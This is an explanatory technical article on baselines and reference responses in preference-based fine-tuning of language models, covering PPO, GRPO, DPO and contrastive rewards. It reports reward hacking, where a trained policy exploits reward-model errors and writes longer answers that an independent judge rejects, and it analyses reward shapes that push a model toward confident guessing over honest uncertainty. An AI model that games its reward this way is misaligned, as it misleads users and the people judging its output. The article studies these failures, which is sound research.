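# Rewarding language models for beating baseline responses: incentives, evidence and failure modes

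## How preference-based fine-tuning works and what a baseline is

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Comparisons are useful because almost anyone can pick the better of two replies, even though few people can write down what makes a reply helpful or well put.

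Preference-based fine-tuning usually rewards a model based on a numerical score for its answer. Some variants instead reward the model for how its answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, called reference or baseline responses. The change can be as small as one subtraction, and researchers disagree about what it accomplishes.

Preference tuning is only part of the training that follows a model's initial training on web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the stage that shapes style and other hard-to-quantify qualities. Developers now combine it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and the leading models go through many rounds of both.

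### From the starting model to the trained policy

Most later work follows a recipe that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team began with GPT-3, which predicts the next piece of text, and produced a starting model by fine-tuning it on good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked competing answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team used those rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, the language model generated answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. The language model in this stage is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer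 a probability.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of answer y, then

P(y beats y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y'))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, four points 98%. To fit the reward model, a developer goes through the preference pairs and minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a loss that shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead.

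Reward models never fit preference data perfectly. The one trained for *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scored the preferred answer higher in about 70% of test pairs, while random guessing would average 50%.

Policy training then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt and y an answer that the policy wrote. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here means the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts, and β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only for text like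 the text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one answer scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 7.4 when β = 0.5. Developers can't do this rescaling directly because it requires a sum over every possible answer, so they use other algorithms to reach the policy.

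Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. At each token (a word or a piece of one), the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than the critic predicted, lowers it for those that led to less, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

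Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), developed by DeepSeek, removes the critic. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt. GRPO then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can fit a policy directly to preference pairs. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model's probabilities. It needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training.

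### What a score means

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If a reward model scores two answers to a request for a poem 7 and 5, and two answers to a tax question 1 and −1, the formula gives the higher-scoring answer in each pair an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding 100 to both poem scores would leave every prediction unchanged. A developer therefore couldn't determine which version is right from any amount of preference data, and the poem's score of 7 is no evidence that it was better than the tax answer that scored 1.

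Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any function of the prompt, C(x), to the scores does not change the fit. In practice a single network scores all prompts, so the score levels for different prompts will not be random, but the loss does not hold them to a common scale.

Subtracting the score of another answer to the same prompt removes C(x), since both scores contain it. Under the formula, the difference is the log-odds that the first answer beats the second. This is a good reason to compare an answer with another before rewarding it, whatever other effects the comparison has.

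### Three things that go by the name of baseline

Both "baseline" and "reference" have several uses in this literature. (They even have a fourth that matters less here: experimenters call the rival methods in their tables "baselines" too.)

In reinforcement learning, a baseline is usually a number subtracted from the reward to reduce noise in the training signal. The signal is noisy because PPO and GRPO estimate which way to move the policy from a limited sample of answers. Both use a typical reward for the prompt as the baseline, which PPO gets from its critic and GRPO from the group's average reward. Lambert gives the standard result that subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the expected update.

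The reference model, which is distinct from the baseline, is the model used in the KL penalty, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty depends on the probabilities the reference model assigns to responses, not on their scores. A policy can therefore incur a large KL penalty for an answer that scores no better than the starting model's usual one, because the starting model would hardly ever have written it.

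Reference responses are texts that the policy has to beat. The baseline score is either the score of one reference response or an aggregate of several scores, such as their mean.

The roles overlap in practice. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the starting model both anchors the KL penalty and writes the reference responses. Another overlap occurs when a trainer subtracts the mean score of some reference responses. That mean depends only on the prompt, so some argue that this kind of baseline only steadies training.

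Where the reference responses come from varies a good deal:

- **Stored answers of the starting model.** Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample several answers to every training prompt before reinforcement learning begins, score them once, and subtract the mean from the policy's score later on. They call the result a contrastive reward, and one of the benefits they list is that it should "encourage improvement over baselines".
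- **Answers from people or from a teacher**, meaning a stronger model. The reference can even be a stock phrase. To train for harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that", on the reasoning that anything the reward model rates above a bare refusal is harmless enough. A refusal would set no useful standard for helpfulness, so there they went back to the starting model, sampled 64 answers per prompt and took the estimated 85th percentile of their scores.
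- **The policy's own current answers.** GRPO's group average is already a comparison of this sort. A reference set that the trainer renews in this way is a moving baseline: as the policy's scores go up, so does the standard.

A project can use more than one of these. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts from the current policy, the initial policy and human writers. It used the comparisons to build the reward model, not to set a baseline score during policy training.

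### Five ways to reward a lead

The centred reward, d, is the score of the policy's answer minus the baseline score. A trainer can turn d into a reward in at least five ways.

The simplest is to pay out d itself, as Shen and colleagues do, so that an answer behind the reference earns a negative amount. Using max(0, d) pays for the lead where there is one and treats all losing answers alike. A still blunter rule gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the average of that reward over many comparisons is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the policy's answer. ("Judge" here covers whatever makes the decision: a person, a reward model, or a language model with instructions to compare.)

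The remaining two apply the sigmoid function to d. Fu and colleagues use sigmoid(d), which under the Bradley–Terry formula is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability, log-sigmoid(d), which is always negative and approaches zero as d grows.

Take a prompt with a baseline score of 2 and three possible answers, scoring 1, 2.5 and 6:

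| Score of the answer | d | max(0, d) | 1 for a win, else 0 | sigmoid(d) | log-sigmoid(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | −1.31 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

In every column, a higher-scoring answer gets at least as much reward as a lower-scoring one, but the gaps between rewards differ. Moving from 2.5 to 6 raises the reward by 3.5 under d, by 0.36 under sigmoid(d), and by nothing under the win-or-lose rule. Sigmoid(d) increases by almost the same amount for the much smaller move from 1 to 2.5. Sigmoid and log-sigmoid are saturating rewards once the answer is past the reference, meaning they keep rising with the lead, but ever more slowly.

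With several reference responses, one must also choose whether to average before or after applying the sigmoid, because the two orders can give different rewards. Suppose the baseline score of 2 is the mean of two references that scored 0 and 4. For the answer scoring 2.5, the sigmoid of the lead over the mean is 0.62. Fu and colleagues would compute a sigmoid for each reference and average the results, which gives 0.55. If the reward is the plain difference d, the order doesn't matter.

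### Reward hacking and the win rate

All five rewards start from a judge's scores, and judges make mistakes. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting those mistakes without doing the task better. This happened when Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on raw scores. The reward model's scores on test prompts kept climbing, but a different judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3, increasingly preferred the starting model's answers. After one pass through the training data, DeepSeek-V3 preferred the trained policy's answer 0.37% of the time on a set of general instructions from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The trained policy's answers were also more than twice as long as the starting model's.

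The failure showed up in the win rate here only because a second judge picked the winners. If the reward model had picked them, those high-scoring answers would presumably have won nearly every comparison. Using a different judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because competent judges disagree. Fu and colleagues had two of their group label 200 comparisons by hand from a later run that used sigmoid(d) as the reward. The two agreed with each other on 78% of the comparisons and with the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, on about 75%.

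Still, researchers mostly report progress in win rates. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' headline finding was that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) goes further and argues that a win rate of some kind, against some chosen source of answers, is the only evaluation that preference data alone can support. Even if that is true, preferences may not remain a good guide to quality once a policy has been trained hard to win them. The dispute over baselines keeps returning to whether a higher win rate means a better answer.

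## The view that a baseline only steadies training, and where it fails

Reinforcement learning researchers have known for decades that subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change what a policy learns to do. Someone who comes from that literature will find Shen and colleagues' phrase "encourage improvement over baselines" odd, because they would expect a contrastive reward to produce the same policy as the original reward. They would attribute any benefit to steadier training, which a trainer can get in other ways.

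This view can be proved for the plain centred reward d, but common training methods break several of the proof's conditions.

### The proof

Let b(x) be the baseline score, which depends on the prompt x but not on the policy's answer. Subtracting it lowers every policy's average reward on that prompt by the same amount and does not change the KL penalty. If one policy did better than another before the subtraction, it still does, by the same margin.

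The formula for the best policy leads to the same conclusion. With π0(y|x) for the starting model's probability of answer y, that policy is

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) − b(x) multiplies the numerator by exp(−b(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so b(x) cancels.

That covers only the end point. A trainer gets there (or part of the way) in small steps, each of which follows an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the average reward fastest. For a policy π, the gradient is

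average over y drawn from π of r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x)

where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that most increases the log-probability of y. Subtracting b(x) from the reward takes away b(x) times the average of ∇log π(y|x). But that average is

Σ π(y|x) × ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all answers always sum to one. The expected step is therefore the same with or without the baseline. The baseline can even be random, as Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, provided that for a given prompt it is independent of the policy's answer. So the proof also covers reference responses that a trainer samples afresh at every step.

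A small example shows what does change. Suppose a policy has two possible answers to a prompt, one scoring 3 and the other 1, and currently writes each of them half the time. Its only parameter is θ, the log-odds of writing the better answer. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse one, and θ moves as follows:

| b | Step after drawing the better answer | Step after drawing the worse answer | Average step |
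|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 | −3.5 | +4.5 | +0.5 |

With b = 2, the average score, every draw moves the policy toward the better answer. With b = 10, drawing the better answer makes it less likely, and the updates favor it only on average.

Zhang and Ranganath reach the same result using win rates in *Preference learning made easy*. They consider objectives that take the probability that the policy's answer beats a reference, apply an increasing function h to it, and average. If h is the logit, which turns a probability into log-odds, and the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the objective is the policy's average score minus the references' average score. The policy doesn't affect the second term, so the references (which they call the "anchor") drop out, leaving ordinary RLHF.

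Under the proof's conditions, stronger references don't push a policy harder, because the target is the same whether b(x) is the average score of expert answers, of the starting model's answers or of gibberish. With GRPO, this holds for every sampled group, not just on average over draws. Subtracting b(x) from every reward in a group lowers the group's mean by b(x) and leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so GRPO makes exactly the same update as it would without the subtraction.

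### Where baselines came from

Most of the methods here descend from REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 and which estimates the gradient above from sampled outputs. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) also traces a very simple baseline, the running average of all rewards so far, to Williams. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, treats baselines as control variates. In statistics, a control variate is a quantity that shares some of the noise in an estimate, so subtracting it can reduce that noise without shifting the average.

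In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) used a piece of text as the baseline, which makes their method a close ancestor of contrastive rewards. They trained captioning models to score well on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. They scored each sampled caption and subtracted the score of the caption the same model would produce at test time, when it always picks the most probable next word. The best CIDEr result on the public MSCOCO evaluation rose from 104.9 to 114.7.

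Their description sounds a lot like an incentive. They write that only samples that "outperform the current test-time system" get positive weight, and that the method forces the model to improve on its test-time performance. The same paper contains the proof that the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Captions that score below the baseline get negative weight, but the weights alone don't create a new objective. With b = 10 in the example above, both answers get negative weight, and training still leads to the same result.

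Later work mostly looked for better averages to use as baselines. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the test-time caption with a baseline from a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende and got better results with no extra computation. Ahmadian and colleagues brought the leave-one-out baseline to RLHF, crediting it to Kool and colleagues (2019). The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. Lambert points out that leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. GRPO's group average includes the answer's own reward, so this guarantee no longer strictly holds. Han and Hu show that the effect is trivial. With G answers in a group, each reward's difference from the baseline is (G − 1)/G times what it would be with the leave-one-out baseline, and a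 slightly higher learning rate offsets this.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a baseline has less noise to remove in language-model fine-tuning than in most reinforcement learning, because the starting model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. When they varied a PPO setting that trades noise against bias, the noisiest and least biased version achieved the highest reward. They still found the leave-one-out baseline much more effective than a running average, so reducing noise seems to be worthwhile when it adds no bias.

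The average reward isn't the best baseline for this purpose. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the one that minimises noise, a weighted average in which answers with a larger ∇log π count for more. Those answers tend to be long, and length also correlates with reward, so Han and Hu think the plain average may be far from optimal.

An average over stored answers from the starting model also becomes less effective at reducing noise as the policy improves. If the policy's typical score rises by five points during training, the stored average stays the same, so nearly every answer earns a positive reward, as with b = 0 in the example. PPO's critic can correct for this, but then the noise reduction comes from the critic rather than the stored average.

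### Answers that the policy didn't write

The proof averages over answers drawn from the policy itself. When the answers come from another source, such as a stored dataset, the average of ∇log π(y|x) is generally not zero, so b(x) no longer drops out.

*Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this can fail in a toy problem with three possible answers, worth 2.5, 2 and 1. The starting policy was equally likely to give each answer. In the 10,000 training pairs, the worst answer came first in 70% of pairs and second in 90%. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives the best answer about 70% of the time.

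Training with no baseline made the policy worse than at the start. Every reward was positive, so training made each answer more likely whenever it appeared in the data, and the worst answer appeared most often. Subtracting the policy's own average reward, the usual baseline, helped, but training still settled on the wrong policy. It reached the right one when the baseline for each answer was the reward of the other answer in its pair, which on average equals the mean reward in the data. Flet-Berliac and colleagues write that "it cannot be any baseline", since the choice here determined which policy training reached.

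PPO and GRPO train on fresh answers, but rarely on answers from exactly the policy that they update. Developers usually generate answers with one software engine and compute updates with another, and Han and Hu explain that the two can give different token probabilities even with identical parameters. In asynchronous training, the answers may also come from an older version of the policy. The standard remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each answer's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the model that generated it. With this correction, the baseline's expected contribution to the update is zero again, so the proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged still holds.

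Those ratios can become very large for long answers, so trainers cap or clip them. Adding a constant to every reward then changes the expected update again. Subtracting the group average removes any such constant, but Han and Hu show that some bias generally remains if the trainer computes and clips the ratios token by token, as is common.

The effect is probably small in preference tuning on fresh answers. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. The toy problem is a better guide than these runs to training on stored answers.

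### Dividing by a group's standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does more than steady training. The standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt, so dividing by it gives some prompts more weight than others.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) argues that such adjustments determine the objective, though designers typically justify them as noise reduction. For problems where an answer is either right or wrong, let p be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. Plain REINFORCE maximises the average of p over prompts, while GRPO maximises something close to the average of arcsin(√p).

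Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, quantify the difference. With large groups, GRPO weights a small gain in a prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%. They also analyzed 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the training signal without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and 24.7% with it if groups were very large. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the division raised their share less, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

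The same arithmetic applies when the reward is 1 for beating a reference and 0 otherwise, with p as the policy's win rate on the prompt. A trainer who combines that reward with GRPO is therefore not quite maximising the average win rate.

It is unclear whether the reweighting does harm. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends dropping both this division and another by answer length. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, dropping both made incorrect answers substantially shorter. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), however, reports that dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation led to accuracies 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 percentage points higher on three sets of problems than dividing by a single global one. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a short experiment on a model with one billion parameters, removing both divisions made little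 difference. That version scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. This is consistent with Davis and Recht's analysis, in which a policy that can learn to solve every problem has the same optimum under all these objectives, although they trade prompts off differently before reaching it.

### Critics and the size of the reward

PPO's critic learns to predict rewards, and its accuracy depends on the reward values it is trained on. Subtracting the baseline b(x) should make prediction easier, because the critic no longer has to learn the general level of scores for each prompt.

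PPO normally uses the critic's predictions both as a baseline and to estimate part of the future reward. Errors in the baseline would only add noise, but errors in the estimated reward also change the expected update. According to Fu and colleagues, large rewards make the critic's targets vary more, so the critic fits them poorly and the policy updates too aggressively.

They offer this as a hypothesis. In its favour, they found that bounding the reward with a sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. But that could also be because GRPO undid much of what the sigmoid did. Two answers that lead the reference by 4 and 5 points earn 0.982 and 0.993 under the sigmoid, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.011. If those two answers make up the whole group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns their rewards into −1 and +1 with or without the sigmoid.

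Rescaling rewards also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. Dividing every reward by a constant s while leaving the penalty unchanged is the same as multiplying the penalty's coefficient β by s, so the policy stays closer to the starting model if s is above one.

Fu and colleagues recentred and rescaled rewards under PPO by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. This didn't prevent reward hacking. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the resulting policy's answers won only 0.12% of comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3, less than after training on raw scores. The result gives some support to the view that a baseline only steadies training, but the running mean covered all prompts together, and a reference score for each prompt might have done better.

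### Rewards that are not linear in the lead

So far the reward has been d or a rescaled version of it. The proof fails at its first step if the reward is instead max(0, d), a reward for wins only, sigmoid(d) or log-sigmoid(d). The baseline score is then inside a nonlinear function, so it no longer lowers every policy's average reward by the same amount.

The effect shows up in the best policy. Take two answers that score 2.5 and 6, and set β = 1. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of writing the better answer instead of the worse one by these factors:

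| Baseline score | d | max(0, d) | 1 for a win, else 0 | sigmoid(d) | log-sigmoid(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 33 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 33 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 33 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 29 |

Under plain d, the factor is 33 regardless of the baseline's score. In every other column, the choice of baseline affects what the trained policy writes. Raising the baseline score from 2 to 8 removes all the pressure toward the better answer under max(0, d) and makes that pressure far stronger under log-sigmoid.

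Zhang and Ranganath note that different functions h and different anchors generally lead to different best policies. But they also prove that if the Bradley–Terry formula holds and there is no KL penalty, every strictly increasing h has the same best policy, and that policy does as well as possible against every anchor. It writes the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

The shape of the reward therefore matters when a policy can't just write the highest-scoring answer. One reason it can't is the KL penalty, and another is a lack of knowledge. A model may be unable to tell which of two dates is correct, so naming either is a gamble, even though the judge will give each a definite score.

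### Gambling and playing safe

Suppose the policy can choose between a safe answer and a gamble with the same average score. In the first case it is behind the reference: the safe answer has d = −2, and the gamble gives −5 or +1 with equal probability. In the second case it is ahead: the safe answer has d = +2, and the gamble gives −1 or +5. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Behind: safe | Behind: gamble | Ahead: safe | Ahead: gamble |
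|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| max(0, d) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 for a win, else 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| sigmoid(d) | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| log-sigmoid(d) | −2.13 | −2.66 | −0.13 | −0.66 |

Plain d gives both options the same expected reward in both cases, while max(0, d) always gives the gamble a higher one. The win-only reward and the sigmoid favour gambling when the model is behind the baseline and caution when it is ahead. Log-sigmoid always favours caution.

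In general, a reward curve that bends upward encourages risk, and one that bends downward discourages it. The sigmoid bends upward below the reference and downward above it, while log-sigmoid bends downward everywhere. The function max(0, d) is straight except for a kink at the reference, so it encourages only gambles that could end on either side of the reference. It gives the same expected reward for a safe lead of 4 as for an even chance of a lead of 3 or 5.

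For example, suppose the reference response to a factual question gives the right date, and the policy has narrowed the date down to two candidates. An honest reply that names both and admits the doubt loses by 2 points. A confident reply with one date wins by 1 if the date is right and loses by 5 if it is wrong. Three of the five rewards (max(0, d), the win-only reward and the sigmoid) then train the policy to commit to a guess. Plain d favours neither reply, and only log-sigmoid favours the honest one.

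Suppose the policy already has a sound answer that beats the reference by 2. It could add a striking claim that may not be true. This would raise the lead to 5 if the claim is true and turn the win into a narrow loss if it isn't. Of the five rewards, only max(0, d) has a higher expected value when the policy adds the claim.

A sigmoid reward can favor guessing even at very bad odds. If a guess has a one-in-six chance of leading by 1 point and otherwise trails by 20, its average d is −16.5, but its average reward is 0.122, slightly above the 0.119 for a safe d of −2. Log-sigmoid can err in the opposite direction. It gives a higher average reward to a certain tie than to an even chance of trailing by 5 or leading by 20, even though the gamble's average lead is 7.5 points.

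All of this follows from applying the formulas to invented scores, not from observation. A real training run may stop long before such preferences appear in the policy, and the KL penalty will weaken them.

The derivation also assumes that the judge detects a wrong date. If it doesn't, the confident guess leads by 1 point whether it is right or wrong. All five rewards, including plain d, are then higher for the guess than for the honest reply. Changing the shape of the reward can discourage risky replies only if the judge can detect their errors.

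### Prompts on which the policy never wins

Both max(0, d) and the win-only reward give zero for every losing answer. If the policy never beats the reference on some prompt, a near miss gets the same reward as nonsense, and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. The only training signal from that prompt is then the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the starting model, so any progress on the prompt has to carry over from other prompts. Davis and Recht say that with right-or-wrong rewards, too, no refinement of the policy gradient will get training moving if the model can't produce a correct answer and nobody supplies one.

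Rare wins are nearly as bad when groups are small. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. Under a win-only reward, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of answers in the group and p is the win rate. With a 5% win rate and groups of eight, about two thirds of groups are useless. Bay and Yearick put the overall share of useless groups on their mathematics problems at 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64.

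Some trainers discard such groups and sample replacements. But according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit in the groups that remain, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. For example, if the policy wins 10% of the time and groups have two answers, every usable group contains one win and one loss. The group average is therefore 0.5, and the winning answer gets a credit of 0.5. It should get 0.9, because the true average is 0.1.

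The sigmoid reward is close to zero, but never exactly zero, when an answer is far behind the reference. An answer that trails by 8 points gets 0.0003 and one that trails by 5 gets 0.0067, so without a division like GRPO's, the three-point improvement has little effect on training. Under log-sigmoid, the same improvement raises the reward by 2.99, almost as much as under plain d. Going from a lead of 5 to a lead of 8 adds less than 0.01 under log-sigmoid, so a policy trained on it learns mostly from the prompts where it is losing. A policy trained only on its wins can't learn from those prompts until it starts to win.

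## The view that contrastive rewards direct effort and discount unreliable scores

The proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the best policy unchanged applies to contrastive rewards, since a contrastive reward is a response's score minus a stored average. Even so, Shen and colleagues list noise reduction as only one of five benefits. They argue that the subtraction also gives less weight to uncertain scores from the reward model and steers training toward answers that improve on the starting model's.

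The theorem offered in support of this view is wrong as stated. The experiments show gains over ordinary PPO, but the baseline isn't the only possible cause. A baseline can help discount unreliable scores if the trainer considers many possible reward functions instead of one.

### How contrastive rewards work

A contrastive reward is the policy's score minus the mean score of k stored answers from the starting model. Shen and colleagues tried k = 1, 3 and 5. They multiply this reward by a factor λ before giving it to PPO.

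λ is the running mean of the raw scores divided by the running mean of the centred rewards. It replaces a common PPO setting that divides rewards by their running standard deviation. Shen and colleagues found that this standard deviation kept growing, so rewards shrank and the policy learned slowly. They removed the division, but worried that subtracting a baseline would then act like a lower learning rate, because centred rewards are smaller than raw ones. λ brings them back up to the original scale.

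Subtracting the baseline makes rewards smaller but leaves the gaps between answers to the same prompt unchanged, while multiplying by λ widens those gaps. Suppose raw scores average 8 and stored means average 6. The average difference is 2, so λ is 4, and two answers that were one point apart are now four points apart. If the KL penalty stays the same, this is equivalent to cutting its coefficient from 0.05 (the value in these experiments) to 0.0125. The method as Shen and colleagues ran it can therefore change the best policy, but because of λ rather than the baseline.

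λ also depends on the zero point of the reward model's scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would leave every lead the same and raise λ from 4 to 54. If raw scores averaged −1 and the average lead were 2, λ would be negative, and PPO would train the policy to write worse answers. At the very start the policy is a copy of the starting model, so the average lead is close to zero and λ could be almost anything. Shen and colleagues describe no safeguard against these cases.

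### The theorem behind the five benefits

To analyse the method, Shen and colleagues assume that every score is either 1 or 0 and that the baseline is a single answer. Write r for the policy's score, r_b for the baseline's score, and r* for the score that a perfect judge would give the policy's answer. Let c0 be the chance that the reward model gives a bad answer a 1, and c1 the chance that it gives a good answer a 0. Their Theorem 3.1 is

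average of (r − r_b) = (1 − c0 − c1) × P(r ≠ r_b) × (2P(r* = 1) − 1)

They derive the benefits from the factors on the right:

- **Penalising uncertainty.** 1 − c0 − c1 is smaller on prompts where the reward model makes more mistakes, so those prompts count for less.
- **Robustness.** If mistakes are equally common everywhere, the same factor is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best.
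- **Encouraging improvement.** P(r ≠ r_b) is larger when the policy's answers differ from the baseline's.
- **Adjusting for difficulty.** 2P(r* = 1) − 1 is smaller on prompts where good answers are rare.
- **Reducing variance.** The factors shrink the reward, and with it the noise.

A simple case shows the formula is wrong. Suppose the reward model makes no mistakes, and the policy and the baseline each give a good answer 80% of the time, independently. Neither is better, so the average lead is 0. Their scores differ 32% of the time, and the last factor is 0.6, so the formula gives 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.192 instead of 0.

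This case meets the theorem's stated condition that r and r_b are independent given r*. However, the proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that the baseline's score matches the policy's equally often whether the policy's answer is good or bad. In the example, they match 80% of the time when the policy's answer is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. If the baseline answer is sampled independently, the stronger assumption holds only when the baseline scores 1 exactly half the time. The proof also writes c0 where the definitions give c1, so the formula needs the two error rates to be equal as well.

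With such a baseline, P(r ≠ r_b) is one half whatever the policy does, so the factor that is supposed to encourage improvement is constant.

That factor measures how much the policy differs from the baseline, not whether it is better. If the policy gives a good answer 60% of the time and the baseline always does, the true average lead is −0.4, but the formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.08. The difficulty factor also gives very hard prompts a large negative weight instead of a small one. It is 0.2 when the policy succeeds 60% of the time and −0.8 when it succeeds 10% of the time.

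It's easy to write down a correct version. Let p and p_b be the chances that the policy's answer and the baseline answer are good, and suppose the reward model has the same error rates on both. Then

average of (r − r_b) = (1 − c0 − c1) × (p − p_b)

The contrastive reward includes a term for improvement over the baseline. Prompts on which the reward model is unreliable count for less with or without a baseline, because the average raw score is c0 + (1 − c0 − c1) × p. Here p is the probability that an answer is good, c0 is the probability that the reward model misjudges a bad answer, and c1 is the probability that it misjudges a good one. If c0 and c1 are both 30%, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the average reward by 0.08 in both cases.

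The analysis also treats the reward model's mistakes as random. Reward hacking depends on mistakes that consistently favour some kind of bad answer, which the policy can then learn to write. Subtracting the same number from the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't reduce that kind of answer's advantage over the others.

### What the experiments found

Shen and colleagues trained the open model Llama 7B on public preference data for dialogue, summaries and safety. They compared the trained model with the starting model and with models trained using ordinary PPO and DPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Three people then voted on the ties. The dialogue and summary comparisons used about 100 prompts per task.

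Against PPO, with five stored answers per prompt, the results in percent were:

| Task | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4 | 52.9 | 14.7 |
| Helpfulness | 48.0 | 22.5 | 29.5 |
| Summaries | 59.0 | 13.0 | 31.0 |
| Safety | 36.7 | 32.7 | 30.6 |

The helpfulness row comes from the comparison of different values of k. The main results table gives 58% wins, 7% ties and 35% losses for helpfulness. These figures look like a copying error because the table gives the same ones for summaries against DPO. The percentages in the summary row add up to 103%.

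With 100 prompts, the gap between wins and losses has a sampling error of about 13 points either way for harmlessness and 17 for helpfulness. The observed gaps of 17.7 and 18.5 points are therefore probably real, but their size is very uncertain.

Two public reward models trained on the same preference dataset also served as judges, and they gave different estimates of how much the method helps. UltraRM ranked the contrastive policy's answers above PPO's 54.4% of the time on dialogue and 51.8% on safety, while PairRM did so 77.2% and 76.3% of the time.

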